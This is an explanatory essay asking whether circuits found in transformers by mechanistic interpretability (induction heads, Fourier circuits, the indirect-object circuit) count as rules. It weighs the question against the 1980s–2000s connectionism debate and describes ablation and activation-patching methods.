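# Whether circuits discovered in transformers count as rules

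## What connectionists denied, and what a circuit is

Connectionism is the view that the best models of thought are networks of simple units whose knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections between them. In the 1980s its defenders argued that such a network can behave lawfully without containing a written rule. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, are related to those earlier networks. Everything a transformer has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part acts on another. Researchers have since analyzed parts of transformers and found mechanisms, which they call circuits, some of which look much like algorithms. The question is whether a circuit counts as a rule and, if it does, whether the connectionists were wrong. The answer depends on exactly what they denied, which was less than a short summary suggests.

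### The view that Rumelhart and McClelland rejected

English speakers can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, and grammarians can write rules that predict most of these judgments, but ordinary speakers could not recite those rules the way a schoolchild recites "i before e". Everyone in the debate accepted this, but they disagreed about the form that such knowledge takes in the head.

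In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described what they called the "explicit inaccessible rule" view, which they admitted was perhaps extreme. On this view, the mind stores the rules of a language as propositions, and the mechanisms for speaking, understanding and judging sentences use them. Speakers cannot report these propositions only because they are held in a closed-off subsystem, or in a code that nothing outside the language system can read. The view also holds that children learn these rules through a language acquisition device, which proposes rules, drops those that don't fit what the child hears, and from the start considers only rules that some human language could have. An explicit rule, in this sense, is a rule stored as a representation that some process reads and applies.

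They proposed instead a mechanism whose construction makes its performance fit the rules, even though it doesn't contain them explicitly. They illustrated this with a honeycomb, an example they credited to the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. The comb's regular pattern comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on each other when compressed. A rule can describe this pattern without being stated anywhere in the wax.

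Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that rules describe behavior. Some readers had taken their earlier model of word perception to show that psychology could do without linguistic rules, but they rejected that reading. The model had units for letters and words but none for common letter clusters, yet it responded differently to strings that obey English spelling than to random strings. Its fit to spelling rules was imperfect, since it gave as much help in perceiving the letters of SLNT, which could not be an English word, as those of SLET. Human readers showed the same pattern. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that rules characterize people's performance closely, though in some cases only approximately, and that the underlying mechanism might be a network.

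The past tense was a deliberate choice of battleground, because psychologists often cited it as proof that children acquire a rule. Children who hear an invented verb such as "rick" will tend to say "ricked". Children who once said "came" correctly go through a period of saying "comed". The network that Rumelhart and McClelland built to reproduce this was very simple. A pool of input units coded features of the sound of a verb's root, a pool of output units coded features of its past tense, and every input unit had a connection to every output unit. Each output unit $i$ added up what reached it,

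$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j a_j w_{ij},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if input unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection. The unit then switched on with a probability that rose smoothly as this sum climbed past the unit's threshold. Training consisted of small corrections. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the procedure raised the weights from the active inputs and lowered the threshold, and in the opposite case it did the reverse. Nothing in the network corresponds to the instruction to add "-ed".

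Rumelhart and McClelland tested the trained network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data, 72 of them regular. For six of the regular verbs, the network produced no answer strong enough to count. For 60 of the other 66, the correct past tense was among the answers that were strong enough, and the network never strongly favored the wrong variant of the regular ending (for instance, the "t" sound of "sipped" instead of the "d" sound of "hugged"). But it also produced "membled" as a past tense of "mail". They conceded that the network was not a perfect rule-applying machine, but replied that children aren't either, since the young children in a 1958 experiment with invented verbs gave the regular form only 51 percent of the time.

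They concluded that an account of how children learn the past tense needs no rule as "anything more than a description of the language". They added that, since the same procedure handles every verb, regular or irregular, familiar or new, one could in a sense call the whole network "one large rule", or in another sense a store of rote associations. They thought neither description quite right, because the associations overlap in the same connections, and similar ones blend and strengthen each other. They were arguing against rules stored as statements that some process consults, which leaves open whether a mechanism with no stored statement in it could itself be a rule.

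### Smolensky's stronger claim

Two years later, the cognitive scientist Smolensky (1988) went further in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, stating the connectionist position in a form that evidence could in principle contradict. He granted that people sometimes follow explicit rules. A physics novice, for example, solves a problem by applying memorized instructions one at a time. Smolensky called the part of the mind that does this the conscious rule interpreter. He assigned perception, fluent speech and an expert's hunches to the intuitive processor. His numbered hypotheses are about the intuitive processor, and three of them matter here.

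Smolensky rejected Hypothesis 4, unconscious rule interpretation. It holds that the intuitive processor also runs on rules in a language-like code, which it interprets one after another, and that the symbols in those rules stand for much the same concepts people consciously use when they think about the task. Smolensky called description in those concepts the conceptual level. Hypothesis 4 is close to the view Rumelhart and McClelland attacked, but it adds a claim about what the symbols mean.

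He replaced it with hypothesis 8, the subsymbolic hypothesis, which has three parts. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which changes according to a differential equation whose parameters, the connection strengths, are the processor's knowledge (8a). A concept that a person would consciously use, such as coffee, corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns (8b). A complete, formal and precise description of the processor is generally tractable only at the level of the units, below the conceptual level (8c).

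Smolensky also rejected hypothesis 10, which says that a good connectionist model merely implements, on parallel hardware, a symbolic program that already gives an exact and complete account of the behavior at the conceptual level. If hypothesis 10 is true, then 8c is false, which he considered a defeat for the research program.

For Smolensky, the disagreement between 8 and 10 was about where the complete formal account lies. He agreed that a quarrel about which kind of machine runs the program would be empty, since a conventional computer can simulate a network and a network can simulate a conventional computer. But when a laptop simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activation values and connection strengths, not for verbs or coffee, so the existence of that program doesn't support hypothesis 4.

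Smolensky allowed that a network could use explicit rules. Suppose a network has enough command of language to store "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity. When the condition occurs, it supplies part of the stored pattern, and the network fills in the rest and carries out the action. With practice, the connections from input to output improve until the network produces the answer before it has begun the slower process of retrieving the rule. Smolensky acknowledged that most connectionist systems of the time did not work this way, but the possibility shows that the connectionist denial concerns fast, unreflective processing rather than everything a network can do.

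His most useful contribution for judging circuits is a qualification to 8c. Descriptions at the conceptual level do exist, and an analyst can derive them from the description of the units. But each of them will fall short in at least one of three respects:

- It will be incomplete, describing only certain aspects of the processing. An account of the past-tense network that covered "walk" and "wipe" and had nothing to say about "go" would be an example.
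- It will be informal, describing complicated behavior in qualitative terms. Smolensky's case is a network built from people's descriptions of rooms in terms of 40 features. It fills in the missing contents of a bathroom as though it had a concept of bathrooms, although no unit in it stands for one, and he thought talk of such a concept might be no more than metaphor.
- It will be imprecise, holding only up to some approximation or idealization. A network of his that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit obeys the laws of physics strictly only when the question is well posed and computing time is unlimited.

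He compared the relation to that between classical and quantum mechanics. The classical description works well within its domain, but outside it the effects of the underlying system become noticeable.

These qualifications can serve as tests. According to 8c, one should not generally expect to find an algorithm in a network that is stated in the concepts of the task and accounts for all the relevant behavior formally and without approximation. Finding one would count against 8c, but Smolensky predicted algorithms that leave out part of the behavior or hold only roughly. Because 8c is a claim about what is generally true, one clear exception in a small network would hardly refute it. Smolensky was also writing about human intuition and the networks of the 1980s, so any verdict on transformers extends his criterion beyond the cases he had in mind.

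### Describing, governing and storing a rule

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "follows a rule" for several different relations. Aizawa (1994) separated them in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, while arguing with the philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson, who had proposed that minds might have language-like representations without the sort of rules cognitive science usually posits.

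A system is rule-described when its behavior fits a rule, whatever mechanism produces the behavior. Such a description in effect specifies which output goes with each input, but not what happens in between. A system is rule-governed when the rule is part of what causes the behavior, so that the system's workings carry out the rule. A system has an explicit rule when it stores and represents the rule itself.

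Aizawa uses a Turing machine to distinguish being rule-governed from having explicit rules. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer whose head moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. In his example, the tape holds numbers as rows of strokes (1 for one, 11 for two, 111 for three), with 0 for an empty square. The instructions are rules that govern what the machine does. But the machine has no explicit rules, because the tape, where it keeps its representations, holds only numbers.

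To add three and two, the Turing machine starts with 111011 on its tape. Its instructions are to move right to the first 0, write a 1 there, go on to the last 1 and erase it. That leaves 11111, which is five. The instruction to fill the gap appears nowhere on the tape. A second device holds a finished list of sums for all numbers up to a hundred. Within that range, the rule of addition describes both devices equally well, but the second does not use it to produce its answers. A third device, a universal Turing machine, reads another machine's instructions off its own tape and executes them. If those are instructions for adding, the rule is explicit. Someone who saw only the sums, and only small ones, could not tell the three devices apart.

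The honeycomb, like the list of sums, is a case of description only. On the explicit inaccessible rule view, the mind belongs with the universal machine. Neither side of the 1986 argument closely examined the middle case, the adding machine, which is where a circuit would belong if it is a rule at all. The connectionists' opponents also did not have to insist on explicit rules. Horgan and Tienson, in passages that Aizawa quotes, described the classical picture of the mind as one in which the system often stores its rules as data but need not. Showing that a network stores no rules therefore does not refute that picture.

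The analogy has an obvious weak point, which is that a trained network has weights instead of a table of instructions. A Turing machine's designer wrote its table, and anyone can point to the line for filling the gap. Training adjusted the network's weights in small steps, and the same weights may contribute to many different behaviors. One could hold that a circuit is similar enough to a line in the table to count as a rule, or that it only produces behavior that a rule describes, as the wax does. One could also take a position between these and hold that the rule is tacit (unwritten, but matched by one mechanism behind all its instances) or soft (open to exceptions even when nothing has broken down). Choosing among these positions requires finding out whether a circuit does the same thing whatever content it receives, how exactly its results match the supposed rule, and how much of the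 model's behavior it accounts for. It also requires deciding whether the rule belongs to the network or to the person describing it.

### What goes on inside a transformer

A transformer language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute what they do by examining their internals. This outline follows *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

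The text first goes through a splitting step that yields tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Dursley", for example, may become "D", "urs" and "ley". Each token selects a vector, a long list of numbers, from a table, and the model then revises that vector layer by layer. If $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads of that layer contribute and $f_i^l$ is what the layer's other main part, the MLP, contributes. The important thing about this equation is that it only adds. No layer overwrites the vector wholesale. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and since it is a sum, they can ask what each component put into it.

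An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the positions up to that point by comparing a vector derived from the current position (the query) with vectors derived from the others (the keys). It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors (the values) and, after one more transformation, adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head therefore has two separable functions, determining where information comes from and determining what gets carried over. Each layer has several heads that operate in parallel.

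The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labor in which attention heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

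A transformer fits Smolensky's description loosely. It runs through a fixed stack of layers, but 8a describes a state evolving under a differential equation. His claim about units, 8b, has held up fairly well. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans, and that researchers have therefore turned to patterns across many neurons, which is roughly what one would expect from 8b. Circuits are the best evidence on whether 8c has held up equally well.

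### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out an identifiable computation. Formally, it is part of a graph of the whole model, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the flow of information between them. In the work discussed here, researchers choose a behavior, assemble prompts that call for it, and look for the smallest part of the graph that suffices to reproduce it. Barez and colleagues define "mechanism" as the organization inside the model that produces a behavior, and say that a circuit can serve as a description of a mechanism.

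The basic tool is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what depends on it. If the behavior collapses, the component was needed. Rai and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Replacing the output with zeros or adding random noise to it is easy, but may put the network in a state unlike any that arose in training. A drop in performance could then come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the component. Substituting the component's average output over many prompts disrupts the network less, but it can still produce an unnatural state. For example, if the normal outputs lie on a circle, their average is the center, where no normal output falls. The most cautious choice is to substitute the component's output from another, comparable prompt.

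That last idea leads to activation patching. An activation is the value that a component produces on a given run, and patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The capital city of France is", where the answer is "Paris", and save all the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The capital city of Italy is", where the answer is "Rome", and save those too.
3. Run it again on one of the two prompts, with a single component's activation copied in from the other run, and see how far the answer shifts.

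Copying an activation from the Italy run into the France run tests whether the component is necessary for "Paris". Copying in the reverse direction tests whether the component is enough, by itself, to bring "Paris" back to some degree. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the shift by the difference between the logits of the two answers, since a component that raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally does not affect which is more likely. A refinement called path patching limits the copied activation's effect to one connection, so researchers can test edges of the graph as well as nodes.

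Doing this by hand is slow, but there are now automatic methods. One of them, ACDC, tests the edges of the graph one at a time and permanently drops those whose removal has an effect below a threshold. Researchers choose the threshold, so the outline of a circuit depends partly on their standards, which matters for the later question of whose rule it is.

Once there is a candidate circuit, one can score it. Let $M$ be some measure of performance on the task. Barez and colleagues define the sufficiency of a circuit as

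$$\frac{\text{average } M \text{ with everything outside the circuit ablated}}{\text{average } M \text{ of the whole model}},$$

and its necessity as one minus the corresponding ratio with the circuit itself ablated. If the whole model separates the right answer from the wrong one by a logit difference of 4, and the circuit running alone achieves 3, then its sufficiency is 0.75. Researchers also speak of a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit run alone reproduces the whole model's behavior on a task. Barez and colleagues advise comparing such scores with those of randomly chosen sets of components of the same size, which is sensible, because a large enough piece of any network will reproduce something.

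Evidence of this kind is stronger than anything the connectionists of the 1980s had to answer. Outputs alone cannot distinguish the adding machine from the list of sums, but intervening on the inner workings might. But an analysis can identify one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior. When researchers knock out a component, others sometimes compensate, so a component that normally produces the behavior can look unnecessary. The scores hold for the prompts tested and may not carry over to others. Ablation also shows that certain components matter to a behavior without showing which rule, if any, they carry out. To find that out, researchers have to propose an interpretation and test it separately.

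Three circuits have become standard examples. Induction heads are attention heads that, with the help of a head in an earlier layer, continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. After "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", for example, the model favors "urs". Fourier circuits occur in small transformers trained on modular addition, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, as on a clock. They turn numbers into sine and cosine waves and combine these. The indirect-object circuit is a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

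## The view that the circuits are rules

The case for calling a circuit a rule begins with the idea that a machine can operate by rules without storing any of them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this point themselves in 1988, while attacking connectionism as a theory of the mind. They defended what they called the classical view, on which thinking consists of operations on symbols, which combine into larger structures much as words combine into sentences.

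### A machine with its program wired in

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists everywhere took classical models to trace regular behavior to explicitly encoded rules. They replied that this was untrue, and that classicists had argued for decades over which rules, if any, the mind represents explicitly, agreeing only that not every rule can be explicit. On that point they cited Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, the rule that leads from one to the other. The Tortoise then wants another rule for using that one, and so on without end, unless at some point a system acts on a rule without looking it up.

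The same goes for computers. Engineers have to hardwire some of a computer's functions, and they can hardwire the whole program if the machine never needs to examine or change it. But a classical machine does need its data, the symbols it writes down and transforms, in explicit form. For example, a program that parses sentences must build an explicit representation of each sentence's structure, but it doesn't need to contain a written grammar.

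Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about minds, decades before transformers existed, but their criterion extends fairly naturally to circuits. A transformer's weights correspond to the wired-in program, and its activations to the data. The test is then whether the activations have parts that stand for things, arranged in a structure that the mechanism responds to. The weights don't need to contain a written instruction.

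One might object that a circuit works with continuous quantities, while rules either apply or don't. An attention head, for example, can put nine tenths of its weight on one word and a tenth on another. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered this objection too. In a classical system, continuous quantities can determine which rule fires, as probabilities did in some expert systems. Several rules can also be active at once, so behavior that looks fuzzy or random can come from strict rules interacting with each other or with a noisy medium. This reply works, but if a defender can blame the medium for any departure from a rule, inexact behavior will never count against the rule, and the claim that the rule is there becomes very hard to test from outside.

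### Three relations between a network and a rule theory

In the same year, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique of the past-tense network. They admitted that nobody can easily point to a rule among a network's units and weights, but argued that this means little by itself, because nobody can point to one in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems either. They then distinguished three ways a network might relate to a theory stated in rules.

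Under implementational connectionism, networks carry out the elementary steps, such as matching an input against memory, and the connections between networks mirror the structure of the rules. The rule theory remains mostly intact. Smolensky, as described above, rejected this view for the intuitive processor.

Under eliminative connectionism, the network replaces the rule theory. According to Pinker and Prince, parts of the network would then have no principled mapping to steps of the program that the rule theory describes, and no state of the network would correspond to that program half-way through its run. Learning would not add the program's components one by one, nor would damage remove them one by one. The rules would only roughly summarize what the network does, whereas a computer program exactly describes what the computer does, at the program's own level.

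Revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism lies between these. On this view, the network contains separable parts that have meanings and combine in lawful ways, but they may differ greatly from the symbols and rules a theorist would have proposed without looking inside the network.

Pinker and Prince were writing about human cognition, but their account of the eliminative option suggests experiments that interpretability researchers can run. Ablation tests whether damage removes one step of a procedure and leaves the others working. Activation patching tests whether an intermediate state carries the value that the procedure would have computed by then. If a circuit passes such tests, the eliminative account is wrong about the behavior that circuit produces, though perhaps not about the rest of the network.

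Deciding between the other two options requires comparing the circuit with the rule people would have written down beforehand. For the sentence about Mary and John, an obvious rule is to find the name that occurs twice and answer with the other one. A circuit whose parts matched those steps would favor the implementational reading. For modular addition, someone programming a clock to add 5 hours to 9 would compute 14 and subtract 12, and would be unlikely to convert the hours into waves. If a network adds using sines and cosines, it has an algorithm, but one that favors the revisionist reading.

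Pinker and Prince do not support every claim that a network contains rules. They regarded Rumelhart and McClelland's work as eliminative, and when some readers tried to soften it by suggesting that the model "really does contain rules", they called such quick reactions unwarranted. They took the model at face value and argued that it failed, partly because it could not represent certain words and could learn rules that no human language has. On their approach, someone who claims that a network uses rules has to find the rule inside it, because lawful output is not enough evidence.

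### Operations over variables

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a criterion for what counts as a rule. He used the term "algebraic rules" for open-ended relations between variables, which are placeholders that an operation treats the same way whatever value fills them. For example, English speakers form the progressive of any verb by adding "-ing" to the stem, even if they have never heard the verb before. Someone who accepts "outgorbachev" as a verb will readily produce "outgorbacheving". A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel is not an algebraic rule, because it pairs nothing with 5.

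Marcus concentrated on functions that apply to everything in their domain and give a different output for every input. The simplest is copying, $f(x) = x$. Such functions make good tests because the correct output for a new input differs from every output the system has learned, so memory alone is not enough. Suppose a learner sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then respond to 1111. People answer 1111, but a standard network that he trained on numbers ending in 0 generally answered 1110.

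The network's answer fits the data, in which the last digit was always 0. It also follows from how the network learns. Each correction to a weight is proportional to the activity of the input unit that the weight comes from, so the weights from a unit that is always off never change. As a result, nothing the network learns about the other three digits transfers to the fourth.

Marcus thought that some networks do have rules. Suppose a network has one input unit and one output unit, and the activity of each unit stands for a number. If the connection between them has a weight of 1, the output copies the input, and if it has a weight of 2, the output doubles it. Either way, the network does the same thing to every number, including those outside its training data. Each unit acts as a variable, with its activity as the current value, and the weight fixes the relation between the two variables.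 Marcus said that such a network implements an algebraic rule, and pointed out that a larger network can copy its input using essentially the same wiring diagram as a digital chip. Networks that spread a variable over many units may or may not implement a rule, depending on their weights. He therefore rejected both the slogan that networks like these cannot represent rules and the slogan that they always contain hidden ones.

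His evidence that some networks meet the criterion without anyone noticing came from a dispute about infants. Marcus and three colleagues had played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and they looked longer when the pattern was different ("wo fe fe") than when it was the same ("wo fe wo"). Within a year, other researchers had proposed at least nine models of this result, several of them meant to show that infants don't need rules.

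Marcus reviewed the models one at a time and concluded that only those with an operation over variables somewhere captured the result, although he rated several of these successes as no more than probable. A network by Shultz represented each position in the sentence with a single unit and each syllable with a number, so a connection with a weight of 1 would copy the first word, whatever it was. Seidenberg and Elman trained their network with an external teacher that compared syllables and gave one signal if they were identical and another if they weren't, which is a rule over variables located outside the network. Dominey and Ramus built two versions of their model, and only the one with memory registers and a comparison operation reproduced the infants' behavior.

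This is good evidence about designs but weaker evidence about trained networks. Shultz had not reported the weights that his network learned, so Marcus drew a simplified version and showed how it could do the task by copying. It remained unclear whether the actual network worked that way. Circuit analysis can fill this gap because it examines the trained network's weights and activations.

Marcus wrote before transformers existed, but an attention head looks like it might meet his criterion. It multiplies the vector at any position it attends to by the same matrix, whichever word is there. This alone doesn't make the head a rule, because the matrix could preserve some words and garble others. To find out, researchers would have to test each head on a wide range of words, including unfamiliar ones.

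### Taking a network apart into rules

Connectionists made the first attempt to find a rule system in the past-tense network. In *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules*, McMillan and Smolensky (1988) began with the network's weights, a matrix of more than 200,000 numbers linking 460 input units to 460 output units. Linguists had already sorted English verbs into eleven classes, eight irregular and three regular, according to how they form the past tense. McMillan and Smolensky wanted to show that the weight matrix was in effect the sum of eleven matrices, each containing the knowledge for one class.

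To get the eleven matrices, they trained the same kind of network separately on each class. In the version that worked best, they also gave each network all the other verbs and trained it to contribute nothing when it met one. This makes each matrix resemble an ordinary rule with a condition attached, since it acts on its own class and stays out of the way otherwise. It also justifies adding the matrices together. If a verb belongs to class $\beta$, the total input to output unit $j$ is

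$$\text{net}_j = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{11} \text{net}_j^{(\alpha)} = \text{net}_j^{(\beta)},$$

because ideally every matrix except $\beta$'s contributes zero.

They scored the results by subtracting two error rates from 1, one for sound features that should have been on and one for those that should have been off. A perfect answer gets 1, and an answer with every feature off gets 0. The original network scored 0.95 and the sum of the eleven matrices scored 0.87, which they judged high enough to produce the correct past tense consistently with few competitors. They concluded that one could describe the same knowledge, with approximately equal justification, as a network with no rules or as a system of eleven rules working in parallel.

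The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. McMillan and Smolensky trained eleven new matrices, using classes that linguists had supplied, rather than extracting them from the original weights. This showed that a network assembled from rules can do nearly the same job, but their own figures suggest that the original network did not work that way. When they chose a coefficient for each matrix so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the original weights, this version scored only 0.52. They also noted that infinitely many matrices would turn the verbs into the right past tenses, and that training had found just one of them.

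In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) started from the trained weights of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. They first used auxiliary networks to break the vectors entering and leaving each head into features, which are directions that ideally each stand for one recognizable thing. They then rewrote the head's calculation as a sum over pairs of features and identified the pairs with the strongest effects. In the first layer, for example, a single pair mostly explained the activity of a feature that becomes active at "then" if "If" has come earlier in the text. Other pairs suppress a feature.

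For most features, about 100 rules of the activating kind gave a good description, but the fit was worse in the higher layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the passages that activated a feature most strongly from passages that did not activate it at all. And a list of 100 pairs is more like Marcus's table of Adam and Eve than an operation over variables. Cases where one mechanism seems to handle every instance therefore support the view better than the fact that researchers can extract something rule-like from a head.

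Aizawa thought that a network needs less than this to have rules. What he called the Syntactic Argument starts from the rules by which a network's units turn each other on and off. If patterns of activity over those units also represent things, then the unit-level rules and the meanings of the patterns together determine which representation follows which. On his view, that already gives the network rules at the level of representations. The philosopher Marcello Guarini disagreed. In *A defence of connectionism against the "syntactic" argument*, he argued that Aizawa had mischaracterized networks, appealing to how cognitive modelers actually use them. A simpler reason not to rest the case for circuits on Aizawa's argument is that it applies equally to any network whose patterns have meanings, so it would have implied that the past-tense network had rules without anyone examining its weights.

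Guarini (1998), who defended connectionism, argued in *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* that people were wrong to locate the difference between classical models and networks in the networks' lack of explicit rules. This contradicts Fodor and Pylyshyn, who held that a connectionist architecture by definition has no means of encoding and applying rules, and that a network could do so only by first implementing a classical machine. If Guarini was right, networks can have even the most demanding kind of rule, the explicit kind. This supports the view that circuits are rules only indirectly, because a circuit's supposed rule lies in its weights and no other process reads it. Guarini also held that networks cannot be understood as implementing tacit rules, which counts against treating a circuit as an unwritten rule.

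### The argument and its weakest premise

Put together, the best version of the case runs as follows:

1. A system can run on a rule without storing a statement of it, provided that its workings carry the rule out.
2. A system's workings carry out a rule if they perform one operation on structured data, in the same way whatever content fills the structure.
3. The activations in some transformer circuits are structured data.
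4. Interventions show that these circuits perform one such operation on their data, and that the model's behavior depends on it.
5. Therefore, these circuits are rules, although nothing in the network states them.

The first premise comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, and the second combines their requirement about data with Marcus's requirement about operations. None of the three drew the conclusion. The fourth premise is empirical and may be true of some circuits but not others.

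The third premise is the weakest, because "structured" has a strict meaning in the classical theory. Whenever a classical system contains the sentence "Jack loves Jill", it also contains "Jack", "loves" and "Jill" as parts. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argued that a network can respect the structure of a sentence without meeting this condition. He used Smolensky's scheme, which represents each thing and each grammatical role by a vector, multiplies every entry of a thing's vector by every entry of its role's vector, and adds together the results for all the pairs.

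As a small example, take "Jack loves Jill" and leave out the verb. Let Jack be (1, 2) and Jill (3, 5), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Jack as subject becomes (1, 1, 2, 2) and Jill as object becomes (3, −3, 5, −5), which add up to (4, −2, 7, −3). Neither (1, 2) nor (3, 5) appears in that list, but adding the entries in pairs and halving gives (1, 2), the subject. If Jill loves Jack instead, the total is (4, 2, 7, 3), so the scheme distinguishes the two sentences. Guarini concluded that a network of this kind handles structure systematically but does not implement a classical machine.

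A transformer partly resembles Guarini's network. Its components all add their results to the same running total, so everything the model has computed about a word (for instance, that it is a name and has occurred before) is blended into one vector. But each token has its own vector, and "Mary" and "John" enter the model as separate items in a definite order, a kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn would recognize.

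Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a vector has no unique set of components, since countless pairs of vectors add up to the same total. Guarini replied that the wiring determines which components count. A classical machine likewise splits "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces, rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", only because its builders wired it to treat spaces as boundaries. The reply suits circuits well. If later heads reliably respond only to one component of a vector, that component plays a part in the computation, and an analyst is not free to divide the vector in some other way.

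The defender can also give up the strict sense of "structured", which makes the argument more defensible. Marcus's criterion doesn't require a whole to literally contain its parts. He counted the multiplication scheme as one possible way to attach a value to a variable, though he said a system would need further machinery to operate on the result. In this weaker sense, a circuit could be a rule without being a classical one, as Pinker and Prince's revisionist option allows.

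### Whether an algorithm has to be a rule

Someone might accept that a circuit carries out an algorithm but deny that it is a rule. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater gave good grounds for this in *Understanding "Rules"* (1998), where they defined a rule as a statement of a regularity, not the regularity itself. Behavior is rule-guided only if a representation of that sort helps cause it, so in their sense only an explicit rule is a rule.

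Hahn and Chater's example of an algorithm without rules is the nearest-neighbor method. To find the past tense of a new verb, it looks up the known verb that sounds most similar and inflects the new one in the same way. It might do as well as the instruction to add "-ed", because similar verbs tend to behave alike, but it neither extracts nor states that regularity. They also warned that a system of if-then rules can carry out any computation, so one could program the nearest-neighbor method in such rules and then call it rule-based. To keep the question meaningful, they required people to say which level of description they mean.

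The defender should concede that an algorithm need not be a rule for the regularity being explained. The nearest-neighbor method carries out only "treat a new verb like its closest neighbor", not the rule "add -ed". The same question arises more sharply for an induction head, which also looks up an earlier case and copies what came next. But the regularity to be explained there is that the model continues repeated sequences, and looking up and copying is a procedure for doing exactly that. A circuit therefore qualifies as a rule only if the operation its components perform is the same as the regularity in the behavior, at a level of description chosen in advance.

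This answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks a rule must be a stored statement, because no circuit of this kind contains one. The two sides disagree partly about what the word "rule" means. Anyone who insists on a stored statement must also say that Aizawa's adding machine has no rule for adding, and that a classical computer with its whole program wired in has no rules.

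## The view that the circuits only produce behavior that rules describe

A connectionist can accept that Aizawa's adding machine has a rule for adding and still deny that a transformer circuit has one. The machine executes instructions one at a time, whereas a network's behavior is the sum of many small influences. A rule may describe that sum very well without matching anything in the process that produces it, as with the honeycomb. On this view, circuits are rule-described but not rule-governed. The best argument for this view is a working model in which even the intermediate steps look like someone applying rules.

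### A network that seems to know Ohm's law

Smolensky and Mary Riley built a network that answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, in which a battery drives current through two resistors in a row. One such question is how the current and the voltage across each resistor change if the second resistor's resistance goes up while the first resistor and the battery's voltage stay the same. A physics student could work this out in steps. The total resistance has gone up, so the current must fall (by Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance). Less current through the unchanged first resistor means a lower voltage across it. The two voltages must add up to the battery's, so the voltage across the second resistor rises.

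Nothing in the network corresponds to these steps. One group of units represents the state of the electrical circuit. It has two units for each of seven quantities, one for whether the quantity has changed and one for the direction of the change. A second group consists of 65 "knowledge atoms", each linked to one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow, such as "current down, resistance same, voltage down". Ohm's law is spread across 39 of these atoms, 13 for each resistor and 13 for the two together, so no single unit stands for it.

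A question fixes some units in the first group, and the others start at random. The units then update one at a time, about 500 times each. An atom with links to $n$ units, of which $m$ agree with its combination and $d$ disagree, receives the input

$$I = \frac{m-d}{n} - K,$$

where $K$ is a threshold, and it switches on with probability $1/(1+e^{-I/T})$. The number $T$, called the temperature, starts high and falls as the computation goes on. Take an atom with six links, and let $K$ be 0.75 throughout. A perfect match gives an input of 0.25, and a single disagreement lowers it to about −0.08. At the starting temperature of 4, the atom is on 52 percent of the time in the first case and 49 percent in the second, so the match hardly matters. At the final temperature of 0.25, the figures are 73 and 42 percent. Active atoms in turn push the units they are linked to toward their own combination.

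Smolensky described such links as soft constraints. A hard rule has consequences whatever other rules there are, but a soft constraint only favors an outcome, and other constraints can override it, so nothing follows from it alone. Adding a constraint can undo a conclusion the network would otherwise have reached, whereas adding a premise never undoes a conclusion in ordinary logic.

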